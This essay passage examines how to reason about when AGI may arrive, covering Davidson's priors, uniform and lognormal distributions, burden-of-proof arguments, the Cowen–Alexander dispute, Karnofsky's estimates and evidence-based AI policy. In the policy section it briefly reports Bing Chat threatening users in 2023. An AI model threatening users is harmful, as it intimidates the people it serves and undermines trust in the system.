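A reader of Davidson's *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* pointed out that the same reasoning should apply to mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and medicine that extends life faster than people age. If each of them gets a decent chance, we should expect many such technologies to arrive. Davidson had worried about this too. He supposed that scientists are trying to build ten transformative technologies and that fewer than one in twenty will succeed in a given decade, which was one of his reasons for keeping the first-year chance below about 1 in 100.

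AGI may also need several separate breakthroughs, which would make it unrealistic to treat each year as a single trial. Davidson tested this by splitting AGI into independent parts, each with its own unknown difficulty. He kept the chance of success in the first hundred years the same and assumed only that at least one part was still missing. In the 1-in-300 case, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose slightly, from 4.2% to 5.4% with two parts and 6.9% with a hundred.

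The result was very different when he assumed that particular parts were still missing. Under Laplace's rule, one missing part left a 20% chance of AGI by 2036, two left 4%, and three left 0.8%. So a person can become confident that AGI is not close if she knows that several unrelated problems remain unsolved, but not if she simply doesn't know how many remain.

Davidson made his estimates in 2021 and deliberately left out nearly everything people had learned about AI itself. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and received only yearly reports of the effort going into AI and the fact that AGI had not arrived. This person would not know that computers can play chess, let alone write software. The largest AI system Davidson considered was OpenAI's GPT-3, which he thought had cost about $4.6 million to train.

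He also calculated that if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, partly because fewer years would remain. The 4.6% is not a forecast for today, since it doesn't account for five years of rapid progress.

In a later review of AI forecasts, Epoch AI rated Davidson's the best of the models that take this "outside view". These models gave later dates than models that use details of how AI works, such as Ajeya Cotra's, which estimated the computation needed for transformative AI and gave a median date of 2052.

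### No distribution is neutral

Someone who doesn't know the date might hope to avoid these choices by spreading probability evenly over the possible dates. A reader commenting under *The basic argument for AI safety* did something like this for superintelligence, arguing that each decade in which it could arrive has a probability of "way less than 1%".

A reader who considers every decade equally likely and gives each less than 1% must spread the probability over more than a hundred decades, unless "never" gets most of it. Superintelligence would then be no more likely to arrive in the coming century than in the century that begins 900 years from now. Not knowing the arrival date doesn't require such a strong opinion about the history of technology.

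The result of spreading probability evenly also depends on the quantity chosen. Suppose a train covers 100 kilometres at a steady speed somewhere between 50 and 100 kilometres an hour, so the journey takes between one and two hours. The chance of arriving within 90 minutes is 50% if every journey time is equally likely, but 67% if every speed is. A passenger who knows nothing more has no reason to prefer either of these conflicting answers.

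The range of possible waits is much wider for AGI, and the disagreement is much larger. If AGI is certain to arrive within 1,000 years and every year is equally likely, the chance that it arrives within ten years is 1%. If a person is instead unsure even of the order of magnitude, and gives equal probability to waits of 1 to 10, 10 to 100, and 100 to 1,000 years, that chance is 33%.

| How the person spreads her ignorance | Chance of arrival within 10 years | Median wait |
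|---|---|---|
| Evenly over the next 1,000 years | 1% | 500 years |
| Evenly over the next 100 years | 10% | 50 years |
| Evenly over orders of magnitude, from 1 to 1,000 years | 33% | 32 years |
| By Laplace's rule, after 70 failures | 12% | 71 years |
| With a 1-in-300 first year, after 70 failures | 2.6% | 369 years |

A person could describe any of these as the view of someone who doesn't know. Spreading the probability evenly over 100 years instead of 1,000 makes arrival in the next decade ten times as likely. Davidson advises against an even spread over years unless there is a reason to expect AGI by a certain date, because an arbitrary end-point gives an arbitrary probability.

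Statisticians have long looked for a neutral prior without agreeing on one. Gelman, Simpson and Betancourt (2017) list five families of default priors and say that almost all the common methods for choosing a prior depend implicitly on how the data will be measured, although in principle the prior should come first. Davidson had a similar problem when his answer changed with the unit he used to count attempts. He came to distrust priors chosen for simplicity or symmetry, and recommended using several classes of real cases instead.

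Neither the 22% from Laplace's rule nor the commenter's figure of less than 1% follows from ignorance alone, because a person can't estimate any date without some belief about how long such things take.

### What added uncertainty does

People usually start with a rough date in mind rather than complete ignorance, and then someone reminds them that no one can really know. That reminder should widen their probability distribution over dates, and the effect can be calculated.

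Suppose a forecaster's median wait for AGI is 30 years. A lognormal distribution suits her estimate, as it is a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the wait instead of adding to it, so the wait can be very long but never less than zero. The log standard deviation sets the curve's width. If it is 0.3, she thinks there is about a two-in-three chance that the wait will be between 22 and 40 years. At 1.0, that range widens to between 11 and 82 years, and at 1.5 to between 7 and 134.

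| Log standard deviation | Median of 30 years: chance of arrival within 10 years | Median of 30 years: average wait | Median of 10 years: chance of a wait over 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01% | 31 years | 0.01% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 49 years | 14% |
| 1.5 | 23% | 92 years | 23% |

She gives AGI about 1 chance in 8,000 of arriving within ten years when she is confident of her date, and nearly 1 chance in 4 when she is very unsure of it. The only difference is that in the second case she admits she could be wrong by a large factor. Her median is the same, and she has learned nothing about AI that would bring it closer. Greater uncertainty therefore raises her near-term forecast, contrary to the distance inference.

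The inference has some truth in it. Uncertainty raises her average wait from 31 years to 92, because AGI can be centuries late but cannot arrive before today. If "far off" meant a long average wait, uncertainty would make AGI further off. But a few very long waits pull the average up, as with the twenty-sided die, so it should not be read as the time she has available. She still gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years.

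The last column of the table shows the same change for a man who expects AGI soon, with a median of 10 years. As he goes from confident to very unsure, the probability he gives to AGI arriving within 20 years falls from 99% to 68%, and the probability of a wait of more than 30 years rises from almost zero to nearly 1 in 4. If no one can know the date, that is a reason for him to be less confident, just as it is for someone who is sure that AGI is decades away.

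### Inferring that AI is near

Some people make the opposite error and go from "no one can rule out AGI within five years" to planning as though it will probably arrive by then. An event that nobody can rule out may have a probability of 1% or 90%, so this inference needs another premise, just as the inference that AGI is distant does.

The post *The basic argument for AI safety* avoids the error. It argues that we cannot be confident that superintelligence is more than a decade away, and that readers should allow at least a 1% chance that it arrives within five years. A 1% chance of something so important may deserve a lot of attention, but it leaves a 99% chance that superintelligence arrives later or never, so the post is not predicting that it is five years off.

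A popular rule of thumb can make the error look scientific. The rule is that something that has lasted a certain time will probably last about as long again. Davidson traces this rule of thumb to Laplace's rule and gives the example of a building that went up a month ago. Someone applying it would expect the building to stand for another month, although we know that most buildings last much longer.

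A reader commenting under *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* used a related argument for an earlier AGI date, counting people instead of years. Suppose the number of people qualified to ask when AGI will arrive keeps growing exponentially until it does. About half of all those who ever ask will ask during the last doubling before AGI arrives. So a person who asks today, if she treats herself as a random member of that group, should expect AGI about one doubling time from now.

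If the number doubles every seven years, she should expect to wait about seven years. But someone who did the same calculation in 1980 or 2000, with the same doubling time, would also have got seven years. The argument works much like Laplace's rule, with people in place of years. It also leaves out the common knowledge that ambitious projects tend to take a long time, as that rule does.

The decades of failure to build AGI do count against very early dates. In Davidson's calculations, counting those years from 1956 tended to keep the chance of AGI by 2036 below 15%, even for people who started out optimistic. Evidence about AI itself could again justify a higher figure, but the fact that nobody can rule out an early arrival could not.

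### Ord's case for a broad distribution

Toby Ord accepts that no one knows when transformative AI will arrive, but he does not infer from this that it is either distant or near. In his essay for Forethought, he notes that his broad distribution, which has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, gives about a 1 in 5 chance of arrival within five years.

In lognormal terms, an interval that wide makes him about as unsure as the people in the lower two rows of the last table. His distribution is also lopsided, since he allows for being wrong by a factor of four on the early side and about eight on the late side.

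Ord bases his wide range of dates on evidence about forecasters. In a set of leading estimates that Epoch AI collected in 2023, he found that every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers, individual forecasts varied enormously, and the researchers' combined estimate of the wait fell by about 30% between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Ord thinks it is reasonable to average the distributions of three experts known to disagree, Cotra, Erdil and Kokotajlo.

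Averaging experts' views gives a median date, which merely widening the range of dates cannot do. Ord's median of 2038 comes from what informed people think about AI, and he could not have got it from their uncertainty alone.

Ord also warns against reducing a distribution to a single date. When he wrote, Kokotajlo's median was four years away. Most people would take "four years" to mean three to five, but Kokotajlo's 80% interval is more than twenty years wide. Ord divides the same forecast by American presidential terms, with 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

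Ord imagines a policy-maker who hears an expert's probability distribution for when transformative AI will arrive and concludes that the expert has no idea. Ord thinks this is a fairly good summary, though it understates how much information the distribution contains. He himself gives about a one in ten chance that transformative AI is more than a century away. In 2015, Ng spoke as if waits that long were the only possibility.

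## How the burden of proof is used to settle the question

People who think AGI is far off often defend that view by asking everyone else to prove that it is near. Nobody can prove when a future event will happen, so they win without giving any argument for their own view. They are relying on a burden of proof, a rule that determines who must give evidence and who wins if nobody does. Courts and drug regulators need such rules because they have to decide what to do even when the evidence runs out, but asking when AGI will arrive doesn't require that kind of decision.

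### Verdicts and beliefs

Suppose the jury in a criminal trial thinks it 70% likely that a man stole a car. It must acquit him, because the prosecution has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. If the owner then sues him and a second jury also thinks it 70% likely, that jury must find against him, because a civil claim only has to be more likely true than false. The juries reach different verdicts from the same estimate because lawmakers think it worse to convict an innocent man than to make him pay for a car he didn't take.

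A drug regulator similarly keeps a new medicine off the market until its maker has shown in trials that it works. A trial with too few patients may have only an even chance of detecting a real benefit. If such a trial finds no benefit, the maker can't sell the drug, but the result doesn't show that the drug is useless.

Someone who is asked about AGI can give a probability, such as "30% by 2040", instead of a verdict, just as the jurors could have said "70%". If she instead treats arrival by 2040 as false until somebody proves it, she lowers her estimate from 30% to zero without any new evidence.

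In *Burden of Proof*, Douglas Walton (1988) defines the burden as an allocation, made within a discussion, of how strong an argument one side needs to persuade the other. He repeats the 19th-century logician Richard Whately's advice to debaters. A debater who argues for his own side when he could simply insist that his opponent has proved nothing is like an army that leaves a fort it could have held. The advice is tactically sound, and it explains how someone can say for years that AGI is distant without ever having to give a reason.

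### When an argument from ignorance is sound

An argument from ignorance concludes that a claim is false because nobody has proved it true, or true because nobody has proved it false. Two examples are "no one has shown that AGI will arrive by 2040, so it won't" and "no one has shown that AGI won't arrive by then, so we should expect it to".

Some arguments from ignorance are good ones. In an example from Walton (2008), *Presumption, Burden of Proof and Lack of Evidence*, historians have searched tombstones and written accounts of campaigns and found no Roman soldier decorated after his death. They can conclude, until someone finds an exception, that the Romans did not give posthumous decorations. The argument works because the historians searched thoroughly and because such an honour would appear on a tombstone.

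Walton also compares two missing people. One is a hiker lost in freezing mountains where nobody has ever survived for a week. After a week without news, we have good evidence that he is dead. The other disappeared from his home in a city some years ago. He could easily be alive, but a court may declare him dead after a fixed number of years so that his family can settle his affairs.

People can look for present signs of how far away AGI is, such as a problem that AI has failed to solve for years or a slowdown in progress, even though they can't observe the year 2040. As with the researcher who sees no path to AGI, what they find is stronger evidence if they would have found something different had AGI been near. Someone who has looked carefully and is unimpressed by AI's progress has evidence for a late date, and can present it without mentioning the burden of proof.

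According to *Conceptualizing Fallacies*, a paper from a 2002 argumentation conference, Walton thought that arguments from ignorance tend to go wrong when one side shifts the burden of proof to the other and evidence is hard to find. A demand for proof that AGI will arrive by 2040 fits this description closely. Nobody could meet that demand today, even if AGI were certain to arrive in 2039.

Ignorance can also be a good reason for caution. In Walton's 1988 paper, a man called Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded, and sensibly handles it as if it is. Walton later gave the example of a 2008 flight home from Chicago, on which the pilot told passengers to refasten their seat belts, adding that he had no evidence of more turbulence but preferred to err on the side of safety. He based his decision on how harmful each mistake would be, since wearing a belt unnecessarily is a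 small nuisance but a passenger without one may be badly hurt in turbulence.

But Larry should not bet money that the gun is loaded, and a passenger who buckles her seat belt has not learned that turbulence is coming. Similarly, a government may have good reason to prepare for AGI within ten years, but its preparations would not be evidence that AGI will arrive by then.

### Cowen, Alexander and the "safe uncertainty fallacy"

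The best-known quarrel over this kind of reasoning was between two bloggers, and it was about catastrophe rather than dates. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, began it with *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. He argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do to the world, and that nobody is good at predicting the longer-term effects of such radical technologies. When people predict a high risk that AGI will destroy humanity, he wrote, the correct response is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Extinction is a distant possibility, but "all the possibilities are distant". By "distant" he meant improbable, and he did not discuss how many years away AGI might be. He concluded that we should go ahead with AI.

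Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He describes the fallacy as reasoning that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He had trouble finding a stronger version of Cowen's argument, so he tried three possible versions.

One version of the argument appeals to base rates. Things that kill all of humanity are extremely rare, so anyone who predicts one needs strong evidence. Alexander asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no record of earlier starships, but few people would take that as a reason to relax. For AI, people can pick whichever record suits them. None of the hundred or so major inventions since the start of agriculture has wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near 0%. Alexander counters that a more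 intelligent species has replaced a less intelligent one about a dozen times in human evolution, and wiped it out every time, which suggests a risk near 100%. His history is doubtful, since *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived at the same time for several hundred thousand years. But he is only trying to show that choosing one comparison over another requires an argument, which Cowen had not given.

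People often make the same appeal when arguing about dates. They say that inventions as large as AGI hardly ever arrive in a given decade, so we should assume that AGI won't. This is a legitimate argument because others can check the record it rests on. But when Davidson worked it through, he got a modest probability rather than zero.

Another version of the argument counts the possible outcomes and treats each as equally likely. If there are a hundred and extinction is only one of them, its chance is 1%. The same reasoning would make the alien starship seem harmless, since the aliens might be scientists, missionaries, traders, or long dead. The result depends on how the outcomes are divided up, so anyone who thinks of another hundred harmless ones could halve the estimated danger. People who spread AGI's arrival evenly over the next thousand years make the same assumption about dates.

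The last version is the rule that a scenario nobody can prove has zero chance of happening. Alexander's example is the start of the coronavirus pandemic. On 14 January 2020, the World Health Organization reported on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of transmission between humans. Alexander recalls doctors who searched the literature, found that nobody had studied the question, and told people to relax because there was "no evidence". Unlike the historians of Rome, who had searched the tombstones, these doctors had no studies to examine. If asked for evidence that the virus could not spread between humans, they answered that they didn't need any because this was the null hypothesis. China confirmed transmission between humans on 20 January.

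When this last version is applied to dates, it becomes the distance inference with its missing premise filled in. Nobody can prove that AGI will arrive by any particular year, so under this rule its chance is zero for every year, and AGI always looks distant. Alexander says that people reasoned this way about AI for years before 2023, and that when no one has any idea when something will happen, "sometimes the answer turns out to be 'soon'". Dates also raise a difficulty that a single catastrophe does not, because small yearly chances add up. An event with a 3% chance each year sounds remote, but it has about a 60% chance of happening within thirty years.

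Alexander's own rule for total uncertainty works no better for dates. He says that if we know nothing about a statement, like "bloxors are greeblic", we should give it a probability of 50%. But someone who knew nothing about AGI would then have to give 50% to its arrival by 2040 and 50% to its arrival by 2060, which leaves no chance that it arrives between those years. She would also be predicting early arrival out of pure ignorance. His better advice is that everyone must do some work to reach an estimate. He put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at 33%, and complained that "distant possibility" could mean 33%, 5%, or 1%.

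### In Cowen's defence

Cowen never said that ignorance makes AI safe, and he does not think AI is far away. In the same post he called AI a transformational advance, predicted that the long calm Americans had enjoyed would end "pretty soon", and said he had funded some work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. More recently, according to a Cato Institute podcast, he signed a statement that AI may become radically more powerful over the next ten years.

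Cowen's case is easier to defend as a comparison between options. He holds that the old stability is ending whatever anyone does about AI, so stopping or slowing AI would also have unpredictable consequences. If every option is deeply uncertain, a vivid account of how one of them could end in disaster is not enough to reject it.

Cowen also argues that we should distrust the pessimists' estimates in particular, because it is easier to destroy than to create, and easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together. A person who reasons about the future from a blank page will therefore grow more pessimistic the longer she continues, whether or not there is any danger. If he is right, we should discount such conclusions. A similar discount might apply to early dates for AGI, since a forecaster can list the steps that lead to it more easily than the obstacles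 nobody has met yet.

This is a respectable argument, but it starts from a claim about how forecasters go wrong that we can investigate. It also leaves open how large the discount should be. Dividing Alexander's 33% by three still leaves 11%, and Cowen did not offer a figure of his own.

Cowen's burden of proof is more persuasive as a rule for governments. The interview description he posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023) reports his view that the worriers need to make a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom for the sake of a risk that is far from certain. Many people agree that the state, like a prosecutor, should have to justify itself before it restricts anyone, and they can hold that view while still thinking the risk is 10%.

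### Karnofsky puts numbers on "that's too wild"

A year before the quarrel with Alexander, Cowen published an email on the same theme, *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI*. Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, complained about the idea that forecasts of transformative AI face "a giant burden of proof". He had spent much of 2021 working out how large that burden was.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he starts from the feeling that a claim is simply too wild, which he admits was his own first reaction. He thinks this feeling usually reflects some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim seem very unlikely. For example, when a founder says that her start-up will be the next Google, we think of the huge number of start-ups that never came close. That thought is a prior, and once we put a number on it, we can ask how much evidence it would take to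 overcome it.

Karnofsky forecast when AI would be able to automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He also thought it at least 50% likely that humans would then stop being the main force in world events, and at least 50% likely that whatever replaced them could build a stable civilisation across the galaxy. From these estimates, he put the chance that this is the most important century in history at 15 to 30%.

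That last claim carries the heaviest burden of proof. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there will be between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, and only one can be the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the prior probability that it is this one falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky replies that people alive now would then be among the earliest humans, and that the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. He thinks it reasonable to allow a 10% chance that a galaxy-wide civilisation gets its start within the next hundred centuries, which gives each of those centuries about a 1 in 1,000 chance. He grants that this is roughly a hundred times lower than his estimate, "so there's still a burden of proof".

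For the date of AI alone, he took his prior from Davidson's calculations, and the burden of proof is far lighter. The last column of the table shows how many times more likely the evidence must be if the claim is true than if it is false to move someone from the prior to Karnofsky's estimate.

| Claim | Prior | Karnofsky's estimate | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| This is the most important century | 0.1% | 15% | about 180 |
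| Advanced AI by 2036 | 8% | 10% | about 1.3 |
| Advanced AI by 2060 | 13% | 50% | about 7 |
| Advanced AI by 2100 | 20% | 67% | about 8 |

(Davidson's figures are for AGI, and the AI that Karnofsky had in mind might arrive somewhat earlier.)

Evidence can supply even a factor of 180. When a stranger says her birthday is 14 March, we believe her, although the prior was 1 in 365, because people seldom get their own birthdays wrong. Arguments about the future of civilisation are much less reliable, and a reader may well doubt that they are strong enough. A factor of seven or eight is a much more ordinary requirement for evidence about AI.

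Economic history is another source of priors. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and the AI that Karnofsky describes might raise that to 100% a year. He calls doubts based on this contrast reasonable, and says they make him especially sceptical of AI arriving by 2036. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly sped up, and one model that extends this longer trend projects that growth will explode between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky warns against relying on the model, which does not fit the industrial revolution well. He also considers the record of failed AI predictions, and decides that it does not justify a massive burden of proof.

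He thought some versions of the "too wild" objection were too general. A person might refuse to believe anyone who claims that their cause is hugely important, or any claim without an expert consensus, and would usually be right. But if people who really did live in the most important century followed either rule, they would conclude that they didn't.

Not all of Karnofsky's priors come from neutral parties, since, as he points out, Open Philanthropy produced three of the four main analyses he relies on. He also overstated his case when he wrote to Cowen that he did not see how anyone could get much below a one-in-three chance of transformative AI this century. Davidson's prior, which he cited in the same message, gives only a 20% chance of AGI by 2100. Someone who found the more detailed evidence about AI unconvincing could settle on that figure and would at least be able to say where it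 came from.

### A remote possibility in 1939

Physicists had a similar argument at the beginning of 1939, which Leo Szilard, who took part, described in his recollections. He had given up on the nuclear chain reaction because he could not make it work, and on 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty asking to withdraw his patent on the idea. Before the letter arrived, he learned that German chemists had split the uranium atom. If the splitting atoms gave off neutrons, these could split more atoms, and a bomb might be possible.

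Szilard wanted physicists to keep any such discovery from Germany. He asked Isidor Rabi, a colleague at Columbia University, to tell Enrico Fermi this, and Rabi reported that Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked how remote, he said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

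Rabi objected to the word "remote", which Fermi had used to justify carrying on as before, but he did not dispute Fermi's estimate. Alexander raised the same objection to Cowen 84 years later.

Szilard said that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions. Each could have told the other that he had the burden of proof, but this would not have settled their disagreement, which was about whether it would be worse to hide scientific results for nothing or to help Germany build a bomb.

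The story comes from Szilard, and people repeat it because events proved him right. If ten per cent was a fair estimate, he would have looked foolish nine times out of ten. Fermi was already preparing an experiment to look for the neutrons, so he was not ignoring the question.

Szilard needed money for his own experiment. His wealthy friends wanted him to be sure it would work before they paid for it, but he had to run it to find out. He borrowed $2,000 from a less wealthy friend and rented a gram of radium. On 3 March 1939 he and Walter Zinn switched on their equipment, and they saw the neutrons that afternoon.

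### Evidence-based AI policy

Lawmakers have had much the same dispute about AI since 2024, when California considered SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent the most powerful AI models from causing mass casualties. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress objected that there was little scientific evidence of such harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that policy must rest on empirical evidence and science. According to the newsletter Transformer, such remarks often imply that because there is no evidence yet that models pose catastrophic risks, policy should not address those risks until we learn more.

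In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) replied to Newsom, Lofgren and several others, including the investor Martin Casado, who wanted no new rules until people understand how AI's risks differ from those of existing computer systems. They also replied to the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, who wrote in 2024 that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies.

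Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is lopsided because researchers study what is easy to measure and companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem and never published a report on what had gone wrong. A clean record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart shortly after launch in 1986.

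Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. *Substantive* rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as a ban on an ingredient limits what a food company may sell. *Process* rules govern how developers work, much like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food packaging. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen process rules, including registering the most advanced models with the government, having outsiders assess the risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By their count, the United States had fully implemented one of the fifteen in February 2025, a government institute for AI safety.

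Their comparison with the tobacco industry is weaker. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on smoking without reasonably positive evidence. But the US Surgeon General had reported the year before that smoking causes lung cancer, so the evidence already existed. Nobody has evidence that strong about what future AI will do. The comparison shows that people can demand proof in bad faith, but not that Newsom or Bommasani did.

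They also give the downsides little attention. They call the downside of registration practically negligible because it only means that some companies fill in unnecessary forms, though a small company might disagree. They answer the fear that process rules will lead to harsher ones by saying this would happen only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. Still, the two sides are closer than their rhetoric suggests. Casper and colleagues quote Narayanan and Kapoor among their opponents, but those two also want incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a *Science* article by the original seventeen authors and three more, likewise write that evidence is far from inevitably going to inform policy.

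The economist John Cochrane goes further than any of them in the Cato Institute's podcast about the statement that Cowen signed. Some of the statement's other signatories want developers to convince a regulator that a model is safe before they release it, as drug companies must. Cochrane would put the burden on the regulator instead. He says economists presume that markets work, so anyone who wants a rule should first identify a market failure and show that the rule would fix it. Until problems appear, he says, "you have to wait and see".

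His advice to wait depends on a forecast. He says that economists should not spend much more time on "things that nobody knows and nobody can know", but in the same answer he predicts that AI will take a long time, that productivity will rise slowly and that people will adapt. His reason for the forecast is how earlier inventions turned out. He does not base his advice on AI being unimportant or far away, since he hopes that it will be one of the defining technologies of the age.

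## Why expecting no change looks like having no forecast

Cochrane's forecast that AI will take a long time and productivity will rise slowly is easy to overlook because it describes a world much like today's. Someone who predicts AGI by 2035 has to explain how researchers will get there, and in 2036 everyone can see whether she was right. But a person can expect the 2030s to be like the 2020s without naming a date or explaining anything, so he may not notice that he is making a prediction.

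Most long-term plans include the same forecast of no change. A couple who take out a thirty-year mortgage on two office salaries are counting on office work to keep paying them for three decades, but neither they nor their bank would think of this as a forecast about AI.

This habit is a *status-quo default*: treating the continuation of present conditions as true until somebody shows otherwise. It supplies the missing premise in the inference from an unknowable arrival date to a distant one. A listener who hears that no one can predict when AGI will arrive assumes that next year will be like this one, and the year after that too, and so concludes that AGI is far away, although nobody has argued that it is. Unlike a burden-of-proof rule, the default takes effect without anyone invoking it.

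### What an option gains by already being in place

In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), the economists Samuelson and Zeckhauser measured how much more often people choose an option when it is the existing one. They gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a list of imaginary decisions. In one, a highway safety commission had to divide its budget between safer cars and safer roads. Students saw the same four possible splits, but only some were told that one of them was the commission's current policy.

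When no split was marked as current, 18% of students chose to spend 70% on cars and 30% on roads. When that was the current policy, 52% chose it, and when a different split was current, only 16% did. This was one of the largest effects in the study. Across all the questions, Samuelson and Zeckhauser summarised the pattern with a simple formula, where *x* is the share of people who would choose an option if nothing marked it out:

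share choosing it as the existing option = 0.17 + 0.83*x*

Two equally popular options would then split about 59 to 41 in favour of the existing one. An option that 10% of people would otherwise choose would rise to 25% if it were the existing one, so unpopular options gain the most in proportion.

In another question, students had to decide how much water a town should get during a drought. They all read the same facts about how much it needed. On average, they gave the town 153,000 acre-feet if the previous commissioner had allowed 100,000, and 200,000 if he had allowed 300,000. Afterwards most students accepted that the group had favoured existing options, but were slightly sceptical that they would do so themselves.

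The main result has held up fairly well. In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with online samples of 311 and 316 Americans. They found the bias in the questions about the safety budget, an investment portfolio and a choice of college jobs, but little sign of it in the one about car colour. They also judged the original study too small to measure the effect precisely.

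Changing the colour of a car on order is free and the result is predictable, while a new job may turn out badly. Some of the preference for existing options may therefore be sensible caution, although Xiao and colleagues doubt that caution explains all of it.

Neither study asked anyone when AGI would arrive. Participants were choosing what to do, from options such as one marked "current policy", whereas forecasters can't choose whether AGI arrives. The water question comes closest to a forecast, because people's answers shifted towards the existing figure even though they had better information. Present conditions could plausibly influence AI forecasts in the same way, but these experiments don't show that.

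### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three ordinary participants sat together, someone reported it in only three of eight groups. Of the ten students who each sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only one reported it.

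Yudkowsky used this experiment in 2017 to explain why so few researchers were working on the dangers of AGI. He thought people who see smoke under a door and stay put misunderstand their own reasons. They believe they stay because they are unsure whether there is a fire, but they will leave when an alarm rings, even though most alarms are false and smoke is better evidence. He concluded that they are afraid of looking foolish, and that when an alarm rings, everyone learns at once that leaving is socially acceptable.

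He argued that researchers who say it is too early to work on the problem are waiting for a signal of this kind, and that none will come because every sign that AGI is near will be open to dispute. When the computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, for example, people could reasonably conclude that chess was easier for machines than they had thought. Meanwhile, each researcher sees that colleagues are calm and assumes they have thought it over and concluded that nothing much will change, when they may only be watching one another.

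Later research supports the part about other people better than the part about alarms. In *Social Influence on Evacuation Behavior in Real and Virtual Environments*, Kinateder and Warren (2016) set off a fire alarm while 150 people were matching pictures, half in a laboratory and half in a virtual copy of it. Of the 50 people who were alone, 26 walked to the exit. That number fell to 9 out of 50 among people beside an actor who glanced at the alarm and carried on working, and rose to 38 out of 50 among people beside an actor who left.

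Only about half of the people responded to the alarm alone, and it had little effect on those with a calm neighbour. Seeing one other person get up had a larger effect. The virtual version probably lowered the response to the alarm, since 68% of its participants guessed that the alarm was part of the experiment, compared with 20% in the real room.

Kinateder and Warren also asked participants how much danger they had felt. The answers did not differ significantly between the three conditions, which fits Yudkowsky's idea that a calm neighbour changes what people dare to do more than what they believe. This evidence is weak, because participants answered afterwards and the difference narrowly missed significance. A review by Kinateder, Kuligowski and colleagues (2015), *Risk perception in fire evacuation behavior revisited*, allows that other people's calm may either make the danger seem smaller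 or lead someone to ignore her own judgement.

Many studies have also examined whether bystanders help a victim. *Bystander Effect* (2019), an article on that research, reports that a 1981 review of over 50 studies upheld the finding that people help less when others are present. It adds that a newer study of security-camera footage from several countries found that large groups were much more helpful than psychologists had thought.

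Katja Grace (2021), who led the 2017 survey of AI researchers, disputes the comparison with fire alarms. She agrees that people are slower to act on a risk when others are watching, but points out that they often ignore real alarms too. She thinks concern usually grows gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people accept the embarrassment of speaking early.

Events have mostly supported her view. People publicly called for a pause in AI development in 2023, and California's legislature passed a bill on catastrophic risks in 2024, even though there was no signal that everyone accepted. Yudkowsky was right that nothing would settle the argument, since Ng was still calling the warnings science fiction in September 2026.

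Latané and Darley tested how people react within minutes to smoke in front of them, not what anyone believes about the coming decades. Yudkowsky can therefore use their experiment as an analogy for how AI researchers behave, but not as direct evidence of it.

### The default in an official forecast

The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has to produce numerical economic projections for Congress to use when it debates taxes and spending. CBO (2026) expects productivity to grow faster over the next ten years than over the last ten, partly because of the wider use of generative AI, but expects slow growth in the number of workers to offset this.

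CBO allows for only a small effect from AI. According to the think tank AEI, CBO adds 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth for AI, starting in 2026. Over ten years, that would make the economy about 1% larger. The budget watchdog CRFB (2026) reports that CBO expects the economy to grow by 2.2% in 2026 and by 1.8% a year after that. According to the American Action Forum, CBO projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of annual output in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

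Those thirty years include most of the dates that forecasters give for AGI. An economy growing at 1.8% a year takes 39 years to double. Karnofsky cites a study of whether advanced AI could push growth above 30% a year, a rate that would double an economy in less than three years. The study found both growth that fast and stagnation plausible in the long run.

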